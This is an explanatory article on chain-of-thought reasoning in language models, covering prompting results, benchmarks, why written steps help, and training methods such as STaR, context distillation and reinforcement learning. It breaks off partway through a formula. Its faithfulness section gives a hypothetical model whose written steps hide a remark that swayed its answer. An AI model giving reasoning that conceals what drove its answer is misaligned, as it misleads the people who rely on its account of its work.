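# Chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning for reasoning: whether step-by-step behaviour becomes native, transfers and is faithful

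## What is step-by-step reasoning in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces a plausible continuation of a text, piece by piece. When the text is a question, a good continuation is usually an answer. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before that answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought (CoT). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined it as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output.

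In 2022, people got a language model to write a chain of thought by asking for one or by putting worked solutions before the question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, even if the user doesn't ask for one. Models that do this are called reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first highly capable reasoning model to let users read its steps. Reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models mostly in their training. Most share the same basic architecture, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious structural difference apart from some experimental designs.

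It is less clear whether that training adds an ability or makes the model do by default something it could already do. It is also unclear whether the gains extend to subjects absent from the training data, and whether the written steps reflect the computation behind the answer. Most controlled experiments on these questions use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because developers of the strongest models rarely publish such experiments. The results may not hold for models many times larger.

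### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it computes a probability $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

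A model produces a chain of thought through this same loop. The steps matter because each token becomes input for the tokens after it. Once the text contains "6 apples cost $18", the model can compute the next quantity from that line instead of going from the question to the answer in one go. Longer chains also involve more rounds of computation, so a model can use more computation on problems that need more steps, as Wei and colleagues point out.

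The choice of first token can decide whether a model writes out any steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) gives an example from Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The question is how many apples a speaker and their dad have in total if the speaker has 3 and the dad has 2 more than that. Starting from the most probable first token, the model went straight to "5", which is wrong. When the experimenters started from the fourth most probable token instead, the model wrote that the dad has 5 apples and the speaker 3, and arrived at 8. The ninth also led to written steps and to 8. Mistral-7B could therefore produce the steps without being asked to reason, but did not do so by default.

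### Changing the input and changing the weights

The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Changing either one can change the answer.

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the prompt is part of the input. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, distinguish few-shot prompts, which include some solved examples of the task, from zero-shot prompts, which include none. A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt includes worked examples that spell out their steps, while a zero-shot one uses only an instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

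Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the change persists for every later input. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model can be awkward to use. It may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, since that is also a plausible continuation (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, and three methods recur in research on reasoning.

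Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the examples' tokens. For reasoning, each example is usually a reasoning trace, which is a complete written chain of thought with its answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) here means training the model on its own sampled responses and rewarding those whose final answer passes a check. In its simplest form, the update resembles that of SFT, except that the model wrote the texts itself and each text is weighted by its reward. Wang and colleagues call a reward verifiable when a simple deterministic function, rather than another model, decides whether an answer earns it.

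Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. With reasoning traces, this typically means SFT on the teacher's traces. Researchers call such training off-policy because the text comes from another source. On-policy training uses text that the model itself has just generated. Developers often combine the methods; DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL to make R1.

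A fine-tuned model learns the format of its training examples, so fine-tuning alone does not produce step-by-step reasoning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full written solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the final answer alone.

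### One word problem, four ways

In early 2025, Hanada gave two systems this problem: Five apples cost $15. Someone buys 6 apples and 2 oranges, pays with $50 and gets $20 back. How much does one orange cost? An apple costs $3, so the 6 apples cost $18. The purchase cost $30, which leaves $12 for the two oranges, or $6 each.

Hanada's demonstration covers a direct answer, an instruction to reason and a reasoning model. For worked examples, the table uses a problem of the same type from Wei and colleagues, in which a cafeteria with 23 apples uses 20 and buys 6 more, leaving it with 9.

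| What the model receives | What it writes | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| The oranges problem, with a request to leave out the reasoning (ChatGPT) | One sentence | $5, wrong |
| A solved problem about tennis balls with its steps written out, then the cafeteria problem | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9, right |
| The oranges problem, with a request to explain the reasoning (ChatGPT) | The price of an apple, the cost of six, the total paid, the remainder, the price of an orange | $6, right |
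| The oranges problem and nothing else (DeepSeek-R1) | The same steps, a check of them, a second solution by algebra | $6, right |

The comparison prompt contained the same tennis-ball problem with only its answer, 11. Given that prompt, the model answered 27 to the cafeteria problem.

R1's response differs from the other two correct ones in its length and in how it checks its own answer. After reaching $6, it wrote "Wait", redid the arithmetic, then solved the equations $5a = 15$ and $6a + 2o = 30$ and got the same result. Marjanović and colleagues found this pattern throughout R1's traces, where the model restates the problem, reaches an interim answer and then reconsiders it, sometimes many times.

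The table illustrates the formats but cannot measure how much each one helps, because each row is a single response and ChatGPT and R1 are different models. Hanada also had to tell ChatGPT to leave the reasoning out. Many chat models now write a few steps for such a problem without being asked, so prompted and trained reasoning are less distinct than they appear in the table.

### The benchmarks

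Researchers measure the effect by running models on fixed sets of problems, and six of these sets recur. GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems, including 1,319 reserved for testing. Cobbe and colleagues had human writers compose the problems so that each takes between 2 and 8 steps of basic arithmetic. MATH500 consists of 500 problems from high-school competitions, sampled from the 5,000 test problems in a larger set called MATH, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024). AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much harder. It has two papers a year with 15 questions each, so one problem changes a score on a year's questions by more than 3 percentage points. LiveCodeBench takes recent problems from programming contests and runs the model's code against test cases. The problems are dated, so researchers can exclude those that a model may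 have seen in training. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which are the hardest part of a set of 448. On the full set, experts in the field score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with more than half an hour of web access on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, so it can reveal whether reasoning training has damaged an unrelated skill.

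Strong models have almost no room to improve on the two easier mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH500. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.4% on both in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The sets are still useful for testing the smaller models in most controlled experiments.

A score usually counts one attempt per problem. Pass@k counts the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same data. Its success rate with one attempt rose almost throughout, but its success rate within 100 attempts peaked in the first few passes and then fell. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, with the model's attempts covering fewer of the possible solutions. Pass@k therefore matters when judging whether training has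 widened the range of problems a model can solve.

### Default, transfer and faithfulness

When people say a model has learned to reason, they may mean that it writes steps by default, that its training helps on new kinds of problem, or that its steps show how it reached the answer, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Native reasoning is step-by-step reasoning that a model produces by default because of its training. To test for it, an experimenter gives the model a question with no other instructions and sees whether steps appear. The experimenter also has to check for hidden instructions that a developer can place before the question. For example, DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, described an assistant that reasons first and then answers.

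A model can have a strong tendency to reason step by step even when this brings very little benefit. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview answered 2 plus 3 with 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions, although the first solution took 39 tokens and was correct. They also examined responses from this model and R1 to three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time, so most of the later checking did not change the outcome.

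Transfer is an improvement, caused by training, on a kind of task that was not in the training data. To measure it, researchers leave one kind of task out of training and compare the model's performance on that task before and after. Hanada describes an early experiment of this design, which tested instruction-following rather than chains of thought. Models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on the type of task left out of training, while models with 8 billion or fewer got worse. Losing an earlier ability through further training is called forgetting, and it can happen even as scores on the trained tasks go up.

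Fine-tuning can make a model reason step by step by default without improving its answers in other subjects, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model on mathematical reasoning traces. The model may then write orderly steps for every chemistry question without answering more questions correctly than before, so the benefit has not transferred. Or the training may improve its chemistry answers only when a prompt asks for steps, in which case the benefit has transferred but step-by-step reasoning has not become native.

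Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. One part of faithfulness is reliance, which is whether the answer changes when someone changes the steps. In the oranges problem, suppose an experimenter replaces "6 apples cost $18" with "6 apples cost $20" and lets the model continue. If it now answers $5, the answer depended on that line. If it still answers $6 without correcting the line, something other than the written steps determined the answer. The other part is disclosure, which is whether the steps mention the factors that influenced the answer. Suppose the question includes a remark that a friend thinks the answer is $5, and the model writes arithmetic ending in $5 without mentioning the friend. If it answers $6 when the remark is removed, the remark changed the answer and the steps left that out. This model could still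 pass the reliance test, because editing its arithmetic might well change its answer.

Step-by-step reasoning can be a reliable default or transfer broadly without being faithful. A reward that checks only the final answer is the same whether or not the steps contributed to it. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions even reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A model that writes steps only on request may still depend on them completely once they are in the text, so a lack of native reasoning does not imply that the steps are unfaithful.

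Correct steps do not show that a model used them to reach its answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had written before giving right answers, and found the logic and mathematics sound in 48. This is good evidence that the steps were valid solutions, but they call a full account of the computations behind an answer an open question.

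Remarks that sound like self-observation need similar care. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce an R1 trace about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, so the sum is 2 + 1. Near the start, R1 wrote "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on traces that it had filtered and human annotators had corrected, so a remark like this may be a habit of style learned from those examples, unrelated to how likely the model was to get the sum wrong.

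## What does a step-by-step prompt achieve, and on which tasks?

In 2022, eight worked examples were enough to triple a large model's score on school mathematics, with no change to its weights. Wei and colleagues wrote out solutions to eight word problems and placed all eight before every test question. The control prompt had the same problems with only their final answers. They reused the eight on all their arithmetic benchmarks except a multiple-choice one, so they did not tailor the examples to each test. These are their scores on GSM8K (the GPT-3 sizes are estimates):

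| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The highest PaLM score slightly beat the previous best of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that picked among its solutions. The smallest models did worse with step-by-step prompts. They wrote fluent steps that made no sense and often never reached a usable answer. Wei and colleagues say the prompts start to help at around 100 billion parameters, although in their table the prompts triple the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

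The gain also depended on the problem. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with either prompt. On MultiArith, a set of problems that take several operations, the step-by-step prompt raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

The 2022 size threshold no longer holds. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is no bigger than the models that failed in 2022. It scored 13.8% on GSM8K when it had to answer at once and 73.6% when it wrote steps. Its training had included step-by-step solutions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites such fine-tuning as one reason the necessary size keeps shrinking. So the 2022 threshold probably applied to models with little such training, not to small models in general.

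### Ruling out simpler explanations

A chain of thought differs from a bare answer in several ways, any of which might explain the gain. Wei and colleagues tested three of these differences on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them.

The gain seems to need meaningful steps that come before the answer, since three variations on the examples all scored close to the baseline. The model scored 5.4% when the examples gave only an equation before the answer, so the steps seem to do more than supply the right equation. (Equations did help on easier sets, where one or two operations are enough.) It scored 6.4% with a row of dots in place of the equation, which suggests that the gain doesn't come merely from extra tokens giving the model more computation. It scored 6.1% with the steps placed after the answer, where they should work equally well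 if they only helped the model draw on relevant knowledge.

The wording of the examples mattered less. When two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same problems, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. Other tasks were more sensitive to wording. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, the score was 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's.

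Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its steps, and fed the question and steps back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The largest GPT-3 model solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems without the instruction and 78.7% with it. Its GSM8K score went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples gave scores of 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the instruction alone produced about four fifths of the improvement that the examples did.

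They also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as using no phrase. Badly chosen examples helped far less than the instruction alone. With worked commonsense questions in the prompt, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

"Let's think step by step" contains no information about how to solve a problem, so a model that responds with useful steps must already have been able to write them. Mistral-7B wrote such steps when experimenters changed only the first token of its response.

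### Why writing steps helps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compute each new token by passing through a stack of layers in order. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, has 64 layers. Within a layer, the model can combine information from all the earlier tokens at once, so it can do a lot of work in parallel. But when each step depends on the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do per token, however hard the question is.

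Writing out steps gets around the limit because the model feeds each written result back in at the first layer and can process it through every layer. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent operations grows from about $L$ to about $L(T+1)$.

The coin problem shows how this works. Suppose a coin starts heads up and six people in turn flip it, leave it, flip it, flip it, leave it and flip it. Write 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The coin is heads up at the end if the number of 1s is even, a property called parity. A model can keep a running parity $p_i = p_{i-1} \oplus x_i$, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $p_0 = 0$, and $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match:

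| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry $x_i$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running parity $p_i$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The final 0 means heads. Each written step uses only the previous parity and one new entry, however many people there are. A model that answers immediately has to process all the entries within its fixed number of layers.

Parity has a shortcut, because a model can count all the flips in parallel and check whether the total is odd. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that even a one-layer transformer can learn parity, although limited numerical precision makes the shortcut fail once the input is long enough. The paper also tests a cleaner case, in which the model must track a series of rearrangements of five objects. Counting doesn't help with this task because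 the order of the moves matters.

Small transformers trained from scratch on this task solved it when they wrote the arrangement after each move. Another group learned to predict the same intermediate arrangements but could not feed them back in as input. Its accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Both groups had the same information in training, so the difference came from reusing the written results.

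Li and colleagues also prove a general result: a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ steps can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can, because each step can fetch the inputs of one gate and write down its output. Without steps, such a transformer is limited to what very shallow circuits can do. For the rearrangement task, the proof that steps are necessary rests on a widely believed but unproven conjecture. The need to write down intermediate results would explain why the dots didn't help LaMDA, since a dot does not carry one.

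The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that training on parity takes many updates if the model sees only final answers. If training also covers the intermediate parities and supplies the correct ones at each step, the paper's one-layer model can learn the task in a single update.

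Kurtulush sorted GSM8K problems by the number of calculations they require and gave them to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, limiting its output to 32 tokens in one condition and 2,048 in the other.

| Calculations needed | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| Written steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

The last column covers only 14 problems, but competition problems from the MATH set gave a similar result. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, because it stayed about as wide when Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the steps' content from that of the extra computation involved in writing them. The result with the dots suggests that the content matters, though it comes from much older models.

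### Which tasks benefit

If steps help mainly by carrying intermediate results forward, they should do little for a question that needs one remembered fact. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step prompts and direct answers from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

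Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. Step-by-step prompts raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference to scores on most tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

Asking for steps raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On the rest, answering directly was almost as accurate. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, and it often appears only in the response, so a user can't rely on it to decide in advance whether to ask for steps. The researchers found no feature that predicted when steps would help on non-mathematical questions.

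They also tried to find out which part of the work improves. They had the model write its plan for each GSM8K problem as a short Python program, then got the answer in one of three ways: the model stated it directly, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. Most of the gain came from working through the program rather than from having a plan, and the interpreter did better still in most cases. This suggests that steps mainly help a model carry out a calculation, which ordinary software does more reliably when the problem can be written as a program.

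One exception is StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Step-by-step prompting gave a significant gain there for 10 of the 14 models. Wei and colleagues had also found that it raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the same model gained less than 2 points, and Kojima and colleagues found that GPT-3 lost about 4.

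In more recent tests, Kurtulush also found small gains on factual questions, between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and a school science test, across three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models already scored up to 95% on the science test when answering without steps and may have seen the questions in training.

Asking for steps can also make a model's answers worse. Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest model Kurtulush tested, scored 28.7 points lower at writing short Python functions when it explained its approach first, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 23.2 points higher. Kurtulush has no explanation for this. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini also wrote worse code with a step-by-step prompt, according to *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), perhaps because OpenAI had already trained them to turn a description straight into code.

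Sometimes a step-by-step prompt lowers performance only because it disrupts the format of the answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning, and some of its tasks required answers in JSON, a strict data format. Under a reasoning prompt, the share of valid JSON fell sharply for 11 of 13 models, from 70.4% to 7.3% in the worst case. The steps seem to have used up tokens that the models needed for the answer, so the drop is weak evidence of how well they reasoned.

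### Longer and more general problems

Wei and colleagues tested whether worked examples teach a model a procedure it can apply to bigger problems or only give it a pattern to copy. They asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, using only two-word names as examples. The procedure carried over to longer names but became less reliable with each added word. The largest PaLM model was correct on nearly all two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. With answer-only examples, it failed on the longer names. LaMDA's accuracy fell from 77.5% with two words to 13.5% with four.

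Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, took the idea much further with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the solver moves blocks into a given arrangement. They wrote several prompts, some for a wide range of problems and some for a narrow one, and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The table covers 261 problems of the easiest kind, where all the blocks start unstacked and the goal is a single stack.

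| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Worked example of checking any plan | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Worked examples of a method for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Worked examples of building one stack | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that steps help only when the examples closely match the problem. These figures only partly support that, since the method for all Blocksworld problems did nearly as well as the narrow one for the two GPT-4 models and better for Claude. But when they tested each prompt on the full range of problems its method should solve, they found a meaningful gain only for the narrowest ranges. Problem size was an even clearer limit, as accuracy fell steeply with larger stacks, whatever the prompt.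 The stacking examples had two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to 20.

They also extended the two symbolic tasks from 2022. On the coin problem, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed at 90% or above until there were 31 people. On last letters, the step-by-step prompt's advantage over direct answers disappeared as the lists grew. The model's answers to long lists tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number, as if it had learned what an answer looks like but not the procedure for producing one.

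Stechly and colleagues tested whether such failures come from small errors that add up. They built long arithmetic expressions out of single-digit operations and tested all 118 possible operations separately. Every model they tried got all 118 right, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. They infer that it had not learned the procedure from the examples. Another possible explanation is that finding the next operation inside a long expression is harder than doing that operation alone, which this check did not measure.

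All three models in the Blocksworld study came out before o1, so its results don't show how reasoning models would do. Later tests on other puzzles suggest that models trained to reason can solve much harder problems but still have a limit. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ordering problems about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect up to a problem size of 1,024. At size 2,048 and high effort, it scored 94.0% on the original wording but 65.0% on a logically equivalent one. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) cites similar work by Shojaee and colleagues, who found that the performance of reasoning models can collapse once a puzzle passes a certain complexity.

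### What the prompt adds to newer models

A step-by-step instruction is mostly redundant for a model that already reasons by default. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They tested eight models on GPQA-Diamond, running each question 25 times with each prompt. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1% from the step-by-step prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Responses took 20 to 80% longer, an increase of roughly 10 to 20 seconds. Because these models can reason before answering under either instruction, the test doesn't show how much the reasoning itself helps.

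The five models without built-in reasoning gained more on average, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in some cases they became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%, which suggests that steps can introduce errors into questions a model would otherwise get right. Many of these models write a few steps anyway unless a user forbids it, so part of the measured gain may just reflect lower scores when steps are forbidden.

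Worked examples have aged less well than the bare instruction. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K:

| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Best score with GSM8K's own worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
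| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral, a model specialised for mathematics, scored almost 10 points lower when given human-written examples. It scored up to 85.5% when the examples were its own correct solutions, so the unfamiliar style of the human-written ones probably caused the drop. Llama gained from both kinds of prompt. In one response that Pushkin and colleagues reproduce, Llama starts with a wrong answer, reaches the right number partway through its explanation, and then argues for the wrong one again. Asking for the steps before the answer makes this less likely.

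How researchers extract the answer can affect the score more than any of these prompts. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its response for an answer in GSM8K's format, and 86.9% when researchers asked for the number in a follow-up prompt.

Reasoning step by step still helps even much stronger models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol with its native reasoning switched off, on problems from HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Asking the model to reason step by step in its visible response raised its score from 39.4% to 60.6%.

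## How is prompted reasoning turned into trained behaviour?

The most direct way to train a model to reason step by step without a step-by-step prompt is to collect good steps it wrote when given one and fine-tune it on them. Developers can also fine-tune the model on reasoning traces from a stronger model, or reward it for right answers without specifying the steps.

### Training a model on its own prompted reasoning

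Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 training questions with answers. They needed only ten worked examples, adapted from those of Wei and colleagues. The model wrote the rest of the reasoning itself, in a loop:

1. Put the worked examples before each training question, and let the model write a rationale (a short chain of thought) and an answer.
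2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the right answer in the prompt and ask again. If the new rationale reaches that answer, keep it but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept.
5. Use the fine-tuned model to write the next round of rationales, and repeat until the score stops rising.

The retries in step 3 let the model work backwards from the correct answer. One prompt contains the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, so the model only has to explain why a cart fits. Without retries, the training data includes only questions the model can already solve, and the loop eventually stops making progress.

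| GPT-J version | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without retries | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with retries | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers only, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. Retries made little difference on GSM8K, where they added only 0.5% of the training problems. They helped more with addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with retries.

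Zelikman and colleagues kept the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, so the CommonsenseQA scores do not test native reasoning on its own. When they left the examples out, the score fell only to 69.9% with retries, but to 60.9% without retries, hardly better than fine-tuning on answers alone.

The filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and some of the rationales that passed only asserted that the answer fitted the question. Sampling more randomly to collect more right answers made the models worse, since more of those answers came with bad reasoning. The loop also needs a model with some initial ability, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, had too little even for arithmetic.

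### Training a model to act as if it had a prompt

STaR uses a prompt to gather training data. A method called context distillation instead trains a model to reproduce a prompt's effect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it for a prompt of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, but the method applies to any prompt. It uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy sees the prompt $C$ and stays fixed, while the student copy doesn't see the prompt and learns to minimise

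$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ gives the teacher's probabilities for a text $X$ and $p_\theta$ gives the student's. The KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The student therefore learns to continue a text without the prompt the way the teacher would with the prompt.

This differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list picks up the counting pattern more readily, but it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

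*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) measured how much of a prompt's effect remains without the prompt after context distillation. The model had 11 billion parameters, and the prompts contained a task description and four examples. Before distillation, the model scored 43.4 with the prompt and 9.0 without it on a measure of overlap with reference answers. After distillation it scored 34.7 without the prompt, so training recovered about three quarters of the difference.

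For step-by-step prompting, the teacher model's prompt would include "Let's think step by step", while the student model's prompt would contain only the question. Training the student on the teacher's whole response would make it write out steps by default. Snell and colleagues also tried training the student on only the final answer, which teaches it to answer without writing the steps.

Developers now apply the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions. *SkillCore* (2026) removes general instructions from records of agents' work, keeps the actions that followed and fine-tunes a model on the edited records.

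### Learning from a teacher's traces

In distillation, the steps come from a teacher model instead. For a question $q$ and a teacher's trace $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which includes the answer, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability for a token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before position $t$. This is the cross-entropy loss again, counted over the teacher's trace but not over the question. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.61, so unexpected tokens count for most.

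The loss treats a crucial calculation and the word "Wait" the same way, and it doesn't measure whether the trace is correct, so developers can control quality only when they select the traces. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains that STaR uses the same loss on its filtered rationales.

The traces used for training have become much longer since 2022. STaR's explanation about the grapes is three sentences long, while the mathematics examples DeepSeek used to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so they give a model few examples of either to learn from.

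Long traces retain doubts and checks as well as the steps of the solution. One of DeepSeek's training examples reduces a competition problem to finding a whole number $n$ for which $n^4 + 289$ is a perfect square. The trace then includes a comment that this seems too simple, followed by a review of the derivation in five numbered points. Later it reaches $n = 12$ and includes a check that $12^4 + 289 = 145^2$. A student model trained on many such traces learns to write checks and corrections as part of an ordinary answer.

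### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

STaR is already close to RL. If a right answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) \,\big]$$

Wrong answers contribute nothing to this expression, just as STaR's filter discards them. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to this objective.

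DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also learns from wrong answers. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each response with the rest of the group. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

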